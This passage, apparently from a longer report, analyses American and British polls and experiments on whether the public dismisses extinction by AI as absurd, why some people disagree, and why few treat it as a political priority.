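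The fall in support for a pause, from 69 to 61 percent on identical wording, is larger. YouGov ran the first poll shortly after the leaders published their open letter, and attention to the news may have faded by the second. Question order is a less likely explanation, because people in the second poll had just answered questions about AI ending the human race, which should have made them more likely to support a pause.

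Naming a cause of extinction seems to affect answers much more than the order does. Before the second poll mentioned any causes, 43 percent said they were concerned about the end of the human race. When it then asked about AI ending the human race, 3 points more said they were concerned. That gap might be chance, but 83 percent were concerned about at least one of the nine causes listed. So at least 40 percent of the sample expressed concern about a particular way for humanity to end, shortly after expressing none about humanity ending.

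Many respondents may not have thought of nuclear weapons until the list reminded them, in which case their later answers were better considered. A harsher reading is that the list created about half of the concern. If it inflated the figure for AI in the same proportion as the total, which rose from 43 to 83 percent, only about 24 percent of Americans were concerned about extinction by AI before YouGov mentioned it. That is a guess, since AI may have needed more or less prompting than nuclear war.

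Similarly, YouGov's 2026 surveys found slightly less concern about "a technology" ending the human race than about AI doing so, even though AI is itself a technology. So are nuclear weapons, which 66 percent had been concerned about in 2023, so respondents evidently did not consider everything the word covers. Naming AI made little difference to the most dismissive answer, with 19 percent not at all concerned about a technology ending the human race, compared with 16 percent for AI.

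Alarming headlines change people's opinions about AI's existential risk only slightly, which suggests that these opinions don't depend entirely on framing. Across three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in 2024, Hoes and Gilardi showed one group five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, and showed a control group none. In the two experiments that used a five-point scale to measure people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm, the headlines raised those ratings by 0.28 and 0.25 points. Most participants had probably seen similar stories before, which would have weakened the effect.

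### Aliens as a baseline

In the second April 2023 poll, 25 percent of Americans were concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race. 80,000 Hours considers such an invasion quite unlikely, and concluded from the poll that the public has a mix of more and less plausible worries. A sceptic might go further and treat 25 percent as the share of people who will say they are concerned about anything. Subtracting that from the 46 percent concerned about AI would leave 21 percent who really are. The same subtraction would lower the figure for nuclear weapons from 66 percent to 41 percent.

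This estimate is invalid because it assumes that nobody who says yes to aliens is also sincerely worried about AI. If 25 percent of people say yes to everything, but they are as likely as everyone else to be sincerely worried about AI, then the remaining 21 points come from the other 75 percent of the sample. The sincere share is then 21 out of 75, or 28 percent.

The choice of aliens is also arbitrary. A sceptic who thought a global inability to have children was the silliest item on the list would subtract 31 percent and be left with 15. At least some respondents also seem to fear aliens sincerely, since as many called extinction by alien invasion likely as said they were concerned about it.

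A better measure of indiscriminate concern in the poll is the 10 percent of respondents who were concerned about all nine causes. Excluding these respondents lowers the concerned share from 46 to 40 percent for AI and from 25 to 17 percent for aliens. This correction removes some sincere pessimists, and it misses people who click at random, because they would rarely choose "concerned" nine times in a row.

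The August 2025 poll let people choose only three causes, so they could not say yes to everything. Sixteen percent picked AI, while 3 percent picked a zombie apocalypse and 2 percent an alien invasion. Careless and joking answers therefore seem to add only a few points to any one cause.

### How large would the error have to be?

The polls agree fairly well when they ask similar questions. Conjointly, another survey company, asked its own respondents YouGov's question in 2023 and got similar results. Rethink Priorities and YouGov also found that similar shares of respondents gave the most dismissive answer, although one survey asked for a number and the other for a word.

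Opinion has also changed in ways that survey error would not produce. In Britain, the share who picked AI as a likely cause of extinction rose from 5 percent in 2016 to 17 percent in YouGov (2023), and 10 points of that rise came after February 2022. Joking and yes-saying are unlikely to have become so much more common, and they would have raised the other causes too. The release of ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023 are a better explanation. Many of the new answers may be shallow, because people without a settled view tend to repeat what they have heard lately. But someone who hears in the news that AI could end humanity and repeats it to a pollster has not dismissed the idea as absurd.

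If most people dismissed the risk outright, they would think extinction by AI impossible or nearly so. Ten percent of Americans chose "impossible" in April 2023, so at least another 40 percent would have to hold that view but have answered differently. The errors described above do not add up to that much, even when the calculation uses an extreme figure for each, counts some people twice and assumes that every error hid a dismissal. Removing bogus respondents raises the 10 percent to 12. Adding 21 points for acquiescence, as in the FBI example, makes 33. Adding 8 points for the effect of earlier questions, which is the entire unexplained fall in support for a pause, makes 41.

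The claim that most people dismiss the risk outright is more plausible if those who give low answers have even lower probabilities in mind. In that poll, 46 percent of respondents called extinction by AI neither likely nor impossible. If 40 of those 46 points came from people who meant "practically zero", a majority of respondents would be dismissing the risk. Some may well have meant that, since the graduates who first gave a 2 percent chance later settled on 1 in 30 million. But a majority would require nearly nine in ten of the 46 percent to be dismissing the risk, and that group includes people who were unsure.

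The answers count against the prediction even if they are non-attitudes. The absurdity heuristic is a shortcut for quick judgements, so it should most influence people who have never considered the subject and have a few seconds to respond. Respondents could have answered "impossible" if they found the idea absurd, but nine in ten chose something else. Some may have been deferring to a pollster who seemed to take the idea seriously, but in that case their sense that it was absurd was weak enough for a survey question to overcome.

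## Was the idea dismissed before 2023, and on what grounds is it rejected now?

People may have been readier to call extinction by AI absurd before 2023, but nearly all the polls on the subject date from that year or later. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT, in November 2022, and prominent researchers had begun to warn the public, so these polls can't show what people thought earlier. The best earlier record comes from Britain, where YouGov has asked the public the same question since 2016.

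### What Britons thought before ChatGPT

In 2016, YouGov asked Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, and 5 percent chose "robots / artificial intelligence". The share was 7 percent among 1,747 adults in January 2022 (YouGov, 2022) and rose to 17 percent by the end of May 2023 (YouGov, 2023).

| Date of poll | Picked robots or AI | Picked nuclear war | Wanted government plans for AI |
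|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5% | 38% | 27% |
| January 2022 | 7% | 43% | 43% |
| Early 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine | 7% | 61% | about 44% |
| 31 May–1 June 2023 | 17% | 55% | 64% |

In 2016 even the people reporting the poll treated the idea as a curiosity. YouGov's article on the results mentioned aliens and zombies but not robots. Christian Today's *Why A Zombie Invasion Is More Likely Than A Religious Apocalypse* included a robot uprising, which 5 percent expected, among the "weird and wonderful" answers, along with zombies and aliens at 2 percent each.

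But a person can leave AI out of a top three without dismissing it. YouGov's follow-up question is a better measure of dismissal. Respondents said, for each threat separately, whether the government should develop realistic contingency plans. In January 2022, 43 percent wanted plans for robots and AI, 33 percent did not, and 24 percent didn't know. Many more people rejected plans for an alien invasion (62 percent) or a religious apocalypse (53 percent), and fewer rejected plans for an asteroid (22 percent). Some of those who opposed plans for AI may have thought the threat real but distant, or the planning useless. But anyone who found the threat absurd had good reason to oppose plans too, so unless many of them answered "don't know", no more than about a third of Britons found it absurd ten months before ChatGPT.

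Dismissal may well have been more common in 2016, when only 27 percent wanted plans for AI. That share had risen 16 points by January 2022, which YouGov reported was the largest rise for any threat on the list. COVID-19 may explain some of the rise by making people keener on planning in general, since support for pandemic plans rose by 11 points and for climate plans by 6. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the disease gave people no obvious reason to increase their support for AI plans more than for pandemic plans.

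YouGov's 2023 article called AI the only category to have risen in 15 months. This is true only if the comparison starts just after Russia invaded Ukraine, when the share picking nuclear war had jumped to 61 percent. That share later fell by 6 points, and some people who dropped nuclear war may have picked AI instead. But AI would have risen without them, because it gained 10 points from January 2022, before the invasion, even though nuclear war gained 12 over the same period.

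Britons' new concern about AI did not make them think extinction was any closer. In January 2022, 9 percent thought an extinction event was likely in their lifetime, and the figure was about the same in 2023. Many people seem to have changed their minds only about how humanity would end.

YouGov repeated the extinction question in January 2025. Shawcroft, a campaigner for nuclear disarmament, reports in *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction* that two thirds of Britons picked nuclear war this time, but gives no figure for AI. In December 2025, YouGov found 75 percent of Britons concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity, but the wording is too different to compare that figure with the earlier results.

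### Chatbots, warnings or films?

At least three things could have caused the British jump between early 2022 and mid-2023. Many people had used a chatbot, prominent experts had warned of extinction, and films had long made the idea familiar. Each would have changed opinion at a different time and among different people.

| Possible cause | When opinion should change | Who should change their minds |
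|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use | After November 2022, and gradually, as more people try chatbots | People who use them |
| Expert warnings | Soon after each burst of warnings, perhaps fading in between | People who follow the news and trust the experts |
| Films | Slowly, over decades | No particular group in 2022 or 2023 |

Films are the weakest explanation of a sudden rise. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, and if a vivid story were enough, robots would have polled above 5 percent in 2016. Zombies and aliens have starred in at least as many films, yet each got 2 percent in Britain in 2016 and hardly more in YouGov's American poll of August 2025. AI started only slightly above them and then rose well above them, so something other than films must have caused the difference. Films may still have made the idea easier to accept, because a person who hears a scientist say that AI could kill everyone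 already has a picture of it, which is not true of, say, a collapse in the ozone layer.

Chatbots fit the timing better. They could also explain why YouGov found in April 2023 that 63 percent of frequent users of AI tools were concerned, compared with 37 percent of people who never used them. But using AI can also reassure people. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, one American remarked that Siri could not even take dictation reliably, so the danger did not feel close. Another thought that because AI makes things up, it would not be put in a position to cause extinction. American concern also did not rise along with chatbot use between 2023 and April 2026. And chatbot use cannot explain why support for government plans rose so much in Britain before ChatGPT existed.

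The 2023 British poll was well timed to pick up the effect of warnings. Field's database entry, *Likelihood of various human extinction events*, dates the interviews to 31 May and 1 June, just after the CAIS statement came out on 30 May. The 18-point rise for nuclear war after the invasion of Ukraine shows that news can change answers to this question within weeks, so a 10-point rise for AI after a spring of warnings is not surprising. The 17 percent figure may therefore have been a temporary peak.

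American polls give less support to the idea that the CAIS statement itself changed minds. Concern about extinction by AI was slightly lower six months after the statement than in April 2023. The technology leaders' open letter calling for a pause came out shortly before the April poll and may already have raised concern, but YouGov had not asked the question before then, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. In Britain, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that 18 percent of people thought first of threats to human survival when AI came up. The figure had hardly changed since earlier in the year, even though the poll took place in the week of the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, when newspapers were covering such threats heavily. Warnings may lead people to pick AI from a list of dangers without making extinction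 the first thing they think of when someone mentions AI.

People can also take a warning seriously while distrusting the person who gives it. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) recorded spoken answers from 1,087 American adults. One question quoted Elon Musk's claim that AI is far more dangerous than nuclear warheads and asked whether people trusted him to manage the risk. Many took the warning seriously, but a majority did not trust him, and several said he was contradicting himself by warning about AI while building it.

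Overall, the timing suggests that the warnings had more effect than ChatGPT, though ChatGPT probably made them easier to believe. Three British polls were taken before both events and one after, so they cannot separate the two effects. The Existential Risk Observatory's American surveys separate them slightly better. The share of people who named AI unprompted rose from 7 percent just after ChatGPT's release to 12 percent just after the open letter, only slightly more than chance could easily produce in such small samples. The share later rose to 24 percent, which suggests that the idea kept spreading long after the first warnings.

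The theory fares better if the rise came mainly from chatbots than if it came mainly from warnings. A machine that holds a conversation makes a dangerous machine seem less strange, so people could have dismissed the idea less because it had become less absurd to them, as the absurdity heuristic predicts. If warnings caused the rise, people accepted an idea that was as strange as ever because experts vouched for it. The heuristic would then be easy to override, and predictions based on it would fail whenever respected people vouched for a strange idea.

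### Can an argument change people's minds?

The controlled experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found that alarming headlines change opinions only slightly. A longer argument, delivered in person, might do more.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey that Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, conducted at an event in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected beforehand, and the audience had another 13 minutes. Before and after the event, people chose from seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times.

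The median answer rose from the 40 to 60 percent range to the 60 to 80 percent range. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

| Had heard or read about the arguments before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
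| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing. Of the 15 who had heard a little, nine moved up, by an average of about 20 points, or roughly one step on the scale. They also became more confident in their answers. The fall among the self-described experts comes from two people and could easily be chance.

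Before the event, people's estimates had no clear relation to how much they had heard about the subject. If people who are new to the idea find it absurd, the newcomers should have given lower estimates than everyone else. But these people had chosen to attend a talk with "Everyone Dies" in the title, and anyone who found that ridiculous probably stayed at home. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent of the 89 people agreed with the CAIS statement, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll.

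The study had no control group and no follow-up, so it can't show whether the change lasted even a week. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because they were not convinced. Those who stayed had just heard a speaker argue for high numbers and may have felt that a higher answer was expected, although the survey was anonymous. Kestin and Soares also waited until after the event to ask people how much they had known beforehand, and an hour of new arguments may have changed their answers. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk. The result is good evidence that open-minded newcomers can shift their views in an hour, but very little evidence about people who dismiss the idea, because hardly any of them seem to have attended.

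### Why some people disagree

The best evidence on people who reject the idea comes from Rethink Priorities. In an earlier survey, the group had found that 59 percent of American adults agreed with the CAIS statement and 26 percent disagreed. In 2023 it showed the statement to 1,101 new respondents and asked them to explain their answers in a few words. About 31 percent disagreed, and two researchers sorted their 342 explanations into themes. One explanation could count under several themes.

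| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | What people wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | 36% | War, pandemics or climate change matter more |
| Not extinction | 23.4% | AI will not cause extinction |
| Not yet | 21.6% | AI is too primitive, or the danger is far off |
| Control | 8.8% | People program AI, can regulate it or can switch it off |
| Benefits | 8.8% | AI will do a lot of good |
| Not capable | 5.0% | AI has no consciousness, emotions or will of its own |
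| Sci-fi | 2.9% | The fear comes from films |
| Not physical | 0.6% | AI has no body |

Very few people openly ridiculed the idea, though advocates of AI safety had dreaded that response for years. Mentioning science fiction was one of the rarest responses. The 2.9 percent who did so are about ten people, or 1 percent of everyone surveyed. One of them wrote that those worried about AI "watch a little too many sci fi movies".

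The largest group compared AI with other dangers. One respondent called it "a little extreme to compare AI to nuclear war", and another wrote that the changing environment would make people extinct long before AI could try. The CAIS statement prompts such comparisons because it puts AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who thinks extinction by AI is quite possible can still disagree that it belongs there. The prediction that people discount unprecedented catastrophes fits these answers much better than the prediction that people dismiss them outright.

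People who said "not yet" also had an argument, though it was often incomplete. Many wrote only that today's AI is not dangerous, as if that meant nobody needs to worry about it now. Rethink Priorities found this striking, since the conclusion follows only if AI will stay harmless for a long time or if people will be able to react quickly once it becomes dangerous. The reasoning resembles normalcy bias more than a sense of absurdity. One respondent had better grounds, having written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity and seen no such disaster in the 39 years since. That is some reason to doubt the forecast, even if the AI of 1984 is weak evidence about the AI of 2023.

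The answers about control and capability are harder to classify. "It will only do as programed" is an argument, and a person could test it by learning how engineers train chatbots. It is also the kind of surface rule that, in Yudkowsky's account, leads people to reject things that are possible. Machines have always done what people set them to do, so a machine that does otherwise seems wrong in the way water flowing uphill does. Some respondents combined an argument with ridicule. One called the risk "really far-fetched" and then explained that AI is only a programmable machine. Another dismissed "catastrophic fairy tales" while arguing that AI has no conscience. These respondents may have reacted first and added the argument to justify their reaction.

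Yudkowsky's 2007 essay gave machines thinking as an example of something people find absurd, and a few of these respondents would still agree. One wrote that no computer was "even close to becoming sentient". But they were unusual by 2023. When Rethink Priorities polled American adults that April, only 15 percent thought it not at all likely that AI would become more intelligent than people. Most of the public had therefore stopped rejecting, or had never rejected, the premise that Yudkowsky expected them to find ridiculous.

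The remaining 23.4 percent said that AI would not cause extinction. Some accepted other dangers. One thought that governments using AI against their own people were a far greater threat than a rogue machine, which is a considered position. Others simply stated that extinction would not happen. The absurdity heuristic should produce flat denials like these, since people seldom give reasons for rejecting something they find absurd. But busy people also write them when a survey asks for a brief explanation.

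A generous count of the people who found the idea absurd would include everyone who denied extinction or mentioned science fiction, which is at most 26 percent of those who disagreed, or 8 percent of the whole sample. Adding everyone who said that AI was controllable, incapable or without a body raises the total to at most 41 percent of those who disagreed, or 13 percent of the sample. A strict count of only the people who mentioned science fiction gives 1 percent. In April 2023, 10 percent of Americans told YouGov that extinction by AI was impossible, which falls within this range.

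Rethink Priorities points out that people do not always know or admit why they believe something. A respondent who finds the idea silly may write that climate change is more urgent because that sounds more reasonable. The share who find the idea absurd could therefore be larger than any count of explanations shows, but even if all 342 people who disagreed privately found it absurd, they were less than a third of the sample. These shares are rough because the survey recruited through Prolific and did not adjust its sample to match the population. The earlier survey did make that adjustment and found even less disagreement.

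### Who is more concerned?

Age affects both how many people are concerned and the reasons the others give for not being concerned. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30 percent of those aged 65 and over. Some of this gap reflects a more general pessimism among the young. In the same poll, 30 percent of the under-30s thought humanity at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, from any cause, compared with 13 percent of the over-65s. British polls had found a similar difference before ChatGPT. In 2016, only 9 percent of young Britons thought humanity would never die out, compared with nearly 42 percent of those over 65.

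Young Britons were not especially worried about AI in January 2022, when 10 percent of 18- to 24-year-olds and 8 percent of people over 65 chose it. Only 162 people in the younger group answered, so the 2-point difference is not meaningful. When Americans answered the same question in August 2025, 21 percent of those under 30 and 11 percent of those over 65 chose AI, and the share fell with each older age group. If the two countries are alike, the age gap opened after 2022, which would fit the chatbot explanation, since young people took up chatbots fastest. But there are no American figures from before ChatGPT to show whether the gap already existed in the US.

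Rethink Priorities split the people who disagreed with the CAIS statement at their median age, which was only 30. The younger half were much more likely to say that other problems mattered more (43 percent against 28), and many of them mentioned climate change. The older half were somewhat more likely to deny that AI would cause extinction (28 percent against 19), but this difference is barely larger than chance would produce. If it is real, older sceptics are more likely to reject the danger outright, while younger ones tend to accept it and rank it lower.

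The gap between people who use AI often and those who never do overlaps with the age gap, and YouGov did not publish figures that would separate them. Harvard undergraduates, who are both young and familiar with AI, do not fit the pattern. In a 2024 survey of 273 of them, which Kestin and Soares cite, only about 40 percent agreed with the CAIS statement, compared with 70 percent of voters nationally the year before. Harvard students are not a representative group, and agreeing that a risk should be a global priority is different from being concerned about it. But their answers make it doubtful that being young and using AI are enough to make a person worry about extinction.

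Concern differed little by political views in 2023, but by September 2026 YouGov found that it had risen from 42 to 61 percent among liberals and stayed near 45 percent among conservatives. The parties have diverged similarly on AI risks in general. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats call these risks very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans.

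A shortcut that compares new ideas with past experience can't easily explain this gap, because liberals and conservatives have lived through the same past and seen the same chatbots. They differ more in whom they trust. Slingshot Strategies found that people's opinions of Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company, depended more on what they already thought of Musk than on the product. Liberals who have come to distrust the people running AI companies may likewise be more willing to believe the worst about what those companies build, though no poll seems to have tested this. If so, some of the new concern is a judgement about the people in charge of AI, and it could fall as quickly as it rose if those people changed political sides. About as many conservatives are concerned as in 2023, so the growing political divide has not yet made them treat the idea as absurd.

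## Why do so few people who expect extinction treat it as a priority?

Most American voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction do not rank it among their top political issues. The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. According to Jain, 27 percent said that extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all respondents called extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

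By subtraction, about 2 percent of voters both expected extinction and named AI, or roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction. The other 4 percent who named AI came from the 73 percent who did not call extinction likely, so about 5 percent of that group named it. Both rates are approximate because of rounding, but they are close. Expecting AI to kill everyone seems to make a voter hardly any more likely to treat AI as a priority, and most of those who named AI were probably thinking of something else, such as jobs.

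The poll's headline, that this quarter of voters "don't care", goes too far because each voter could pick only two issues. Someone who ranked AI third, behind the cost of living and health care, would count as not caring.

### Where AI ranks among other issues

Most people also seem to worry little about AI from day to day. In a June 2023 survey of American adults by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI was 15 percent, but 68 percent of adults worried at most a little in their daily lives about AI's possible negative effects on themselves or society. The question covered every kind of harm, so even fewer people probably worried much about extinction.

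Pollsters have since measured AI's importance to Americans in several ways. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, a presentation by a firm that tests messages for Democrats, ranks AI among 39 issues. Gallup (2026) asked 1,001 adults to name the country's most important problem in their own words. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports two surveys from October 2026, one by Gallup and one by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (AP-NORC).

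| Survey | What respondents judged | AI's result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research, early 2026 | Importance of 39 issues | 29th | AI had risen more than any other issue in a year |
| Gallup, 1–17 May 2026 | Most important problem, in their own words | "Computers/technology" under 0.5% | Government and poor leadership 26%, cost of living 15% |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026, in Jain | Top two issues | 6% | |
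| AP-NORC, 8–12 October 2026, in EconoTimes | Most important issues for their vote | 35% | Economy 85%, cost of living 84%, health care 69%, Iran war 64% |
| Gallup, 1–19 October 2026, in EconoTimes | Issues "extremely important" to their vote | Data-centre construction 30% | Iran 47% |

The rise from 6 percent in June to 35 percent in October is mostly due to the change of question. The five AP-NORC figures add up to 337 percent, so the average respondent named at least three issues, while The Argument allowed only two. Concern about AI may well have also grown somewhat, given the warnings from AI companies in September. But none of these surveys measured concern about extinction separately. The October figure includes people worried about their jobs, and people who oppose data centres may be concerned about electricity bills.

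Gallup's open question is the hardest test, because respondents had to think of AI on their own. Hardly any did, but hardly any named more familiar threats either. One percent named the environment, pollution or climate change, and less than half a percent named diseases. More named war, with 5 percent naming war in the Middle East and 4 percent war in general, but the United States was fighting Iran at the time.

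If people neglected AI because it is unlike anything they have known, they should have named climate change much more often, since most Americans have lived through heatwaves or floods. The comparison is imperfect because Gallup asked about problems facing the country "today", so people who saw either danger as a future one had a reason not to name it.

### How likely would extinction have to be?

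*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) examines extinction as a priority more directly. It covers extinction from any cause, including nuclear war, asteroids, engineered pandemics and AI. The psychologists ran five studies between July 2022 and March 2024, four in the United States with 2,004 participants in total and one in China with 143. They recruited everyone online and did not claim that the samples represented either country.

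Few people didn't mind extinction or thought nothing could prevent it, though either view might explain why someone gives it a low priority. Between 66 and 70 percent of participants in three studies said that extinction within a century would be bad, 7 to 9 percent said it would be good, and the rest said neither. In the first American study, 92 percent thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk at least slightly.

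Participants did not think extinction was especially unlikely either. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction this century was 5 percent in two American studies and 15 percent in China, although the difference between the countries could be due to chance. About three quarters of participants in each study put it at 1 percent or higher.

The researchers then asked how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it should become the highest priority of governments and society. The median answer was 30 percent in the United States and 40 percent in China. For 71 percent of participants in the United States and 64 percent in China, this threshold was higher than their own estimate of the risk, so by their own standards extinction was not likely enough to be the top priority.

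Yet 63 percent of the same Americans agreed that reducing the risk "should be the very highest priority". Since 71 percent had given numbers implying otherwise, at least 34 percent must have done both. Some of them were probably agreeing with a worthy-sounding statement that mentioned no alternatives. Others may have had little idea what numbers to give, which is common when people estimate rare events.

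The issues people compared extinction with made a large difference in a later study. Coleman and colleagues asked 251 Americans to rank eight issues by how much society should prioritise them. Extinction came sixth by average rank, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes.

People disagreed more about where to rank extinction than about where to rank any other issue. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers spread around their average, was 2.7 places. Answers scattered evenly from first to eighth would have given 2.3. A larger spread requires many answers near both ends, so sixth place was not a typical answer. Some people probably put extinction first or second, while a larger group put it last or nearly last.

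### Two attempts to change people's priorities

Coleman and colleagues tested whether people would give extinction a higher priority if they thought harder about what was at stake. In January 2023 they described to 1,000 Americans a hypothetical risk that would kill everyone in the world, and asked how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. Half first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. The researchers expected the contrast to show how much worse extinction would be.

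Participants who had considered the city required a median likelihood of 9.5 percent before putting extinction first, compared with 20 percent for the others. Even 9.5 percent is very high if people weigh risks by expected deaths, meaning the number who would die multiplied by the chance of it happening. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so someone who required a 50 percent chance before putting the city first should, by this reasoning, put extinction first at about 0.006 percent.

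Lowering the threshold had no clear effect on how people said they would divide limited resources between preventing extinction and five current issues, such as health care and homelessness. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the current issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the average was 0.64 for those who had considered the city and 0.54 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

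The experiment could have missed a modest effect. The share of people who required a higher likelihood of extinction than they expected fell from 75 to 63 percent, a difference of only about one person in eight. If each of those people had moved two points towards making extinction a priority, the average would have risen by about 0.25, just within the study's margin of error. The result rules out a large shift across the whole group.

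In March 2023 the researchers gave some of their 568 participants a 10-to-15-minute course in expected-value reasoning, which means multiplying how likely an outcome is by how good or bad it would be. One exercise concerned a volcano that was unlikely to erupt but could kill thousands, so it was worth preparing for. Most people understood the method (85 percent got at least two of three practice problems right). The researchers then told them to use it in answering questions about extinction.

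The course did not raise the priority people gave to extinction risk. Trained participants scored −0.69 on the same scale and untrained ones −0.68, and both groups required about the same likelihood of extinction before they would put it first (20 and 22 percent). But the trained group thought extinction less likely, with a median estimate of 5 percent compared with 12 percent, so a larger share of them considered it too unlikely to come first (77 percent compared with 61 percent). The exercises may have got people thinking about small probabilities, as the list of rare events may have done in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey.

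Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed and depend little on their stated beliefs about the risk. They also acknowledge that participants may already have been weighing probability against stakes, or may not have known how to apply the lesson to extinction.

The results of the two experiments give some reason to doubt that priorities are fixed. Untrained participants in March scored −0.68, leaning towards current issues, while the comparison group in January had scored 0.54, leaning towards extinction. The 1.2-point gap is far larger than the effect of either experiment. It may come from the wording or order of the questions, since the January participants had just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened, and the March participants had first estimated how likely extinction was.

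### Support for regulation

A large majority of Americans who don't list AI among their priorities still want the government to control it. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll in which 73 percent were concerned about human survival, 91 percent thought it important to set guardrails for AI, and 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

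The public still favors regulating AI when people have to choose between policies. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from the pro-regulation AI Policy Institute, describes the institute's June survey of 1,007 likely voters. Voters preferred mandatory standards both to no regulation (78 percent to 8) and to a ban on more powerful AI (66 to 21). They also preferred a ban to no regulation (63 to 17). People who were just agreeing with whatever sounded safe should have preferred the ban to the standards.

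This support is weak evidence that people expect extinction, because there are many other reasons to want AI regulated. A quarter of Quinnipiac's respondents were not concerned about survival, so at least 11 percent of the sample supported safety standards without that concern. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report an AP-NORC poll in which about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. That is closer to what people who warn of extinction are asking for, but about as many adults said protecting workers was that important.

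Supporting a policy in a survey also requires no sacrifice from the respondent. Quinnipiac did mention a drawback, slower development, but it would mostly affect AI companies. The many respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good may even have seen a delay as a benefit. A pollster could learn more by asking whether people would pay higher taxes for AI safety, or vote for a candidate who favoured it but disagreed with them about health care.

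Politicians have little reason to act on this kind of support if they expect nobody to base their vote on it. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) reports an April survey of senior congressional staff. Six percent expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues in the midterm elections, compared with 93 percent for inflation and the cost of living.

### Why belief and priority come apart

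People may say extinction is likely while still feeling that it is absurd. They would then follow the argument, or repeat what they have heard, without treating the danger as real. This would explain why expecting extinction made so little difference to voters' priorities in The Argument's poll, although the same pattern would appear if respondents made up their answers on the spot.

Advocates who have tried to mobilise people offer some support for this explanation. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group, and messages about jobs and children did best. They argue that people struggle to engage with a danger that has no reference point in their own lives, so accepting it feels like "a leap of faith". They also found that people rarely searched the web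 for "AI extinction", even after the CAIS statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots.

But people can lack a personal reference point for a danger without finding it absurd. Trippenbach and colleagues also blame people's reluctance to think about death, which should weaken messages about any deadly threat, even a familiar one. They consider nuclear war an exception, because many viewers of the 1983 television film *The Day After* remembered the Second World War. That fits the idea that precedent moves people to act. However, Americans' low concern about nuclear weapons in 2016 suggests that precedent alone does not keep people worried about a danger.

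A simpler explanation is that extinction seems far off. In April 2023, more than half of the Americans who thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within fifty years did not think it was that likely within ten. Someone who expects extinction decades from now has reason to worry first about more immediate problems, such as rent. Jain and a colleague argued that AI's dangers stay theoretical until voters see the effects in their own lives. As evidence, they noted that software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already most common, were the only industries in which voters did not oppose a ban on automation.

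Jain compared AI extinction risk with abortion. Ending the constitutional right to abortion was always unpopular, but polls did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended it. Nobody would be left to react to extinction, so public opinion would have to respond to some smaller disaster first, as Posner thought when he wrote about the tsunami.

Even the nearer dangers of AI feel personal to relatively few people. In March 2026, 79 percent of Americans told Blue Rose Research they were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI, but only 56 percent were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 percent of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points in a year. If nearly three quarters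 of workers do not worry about losing their own jobs to technology, it is unsurprising that few people make extinction a political priority.

People may do nothing about extinction themselves because they feel powerless. Coleman and colleagues asked how far different groups could reduce the risk of extinction if they wanted to, on a scale from 1 to 7. Governments scored 5.8 on average, companies 4.9 and ordinary citizens 3.0. But feeling powerless does not explain why people rank extinction low among society's priorities, since they think governments could do a lot to reduce the risk.

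Voters may still feel that they have no way to make governments act. In July 2026, 51 percent of adults told Pew Research Center they agreed with neither party on AI policy, and Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either party is better at handling AI. A voter who is terrified of AI but sees no difference between the candidates on AI has no reason to let the issue decide their vote.

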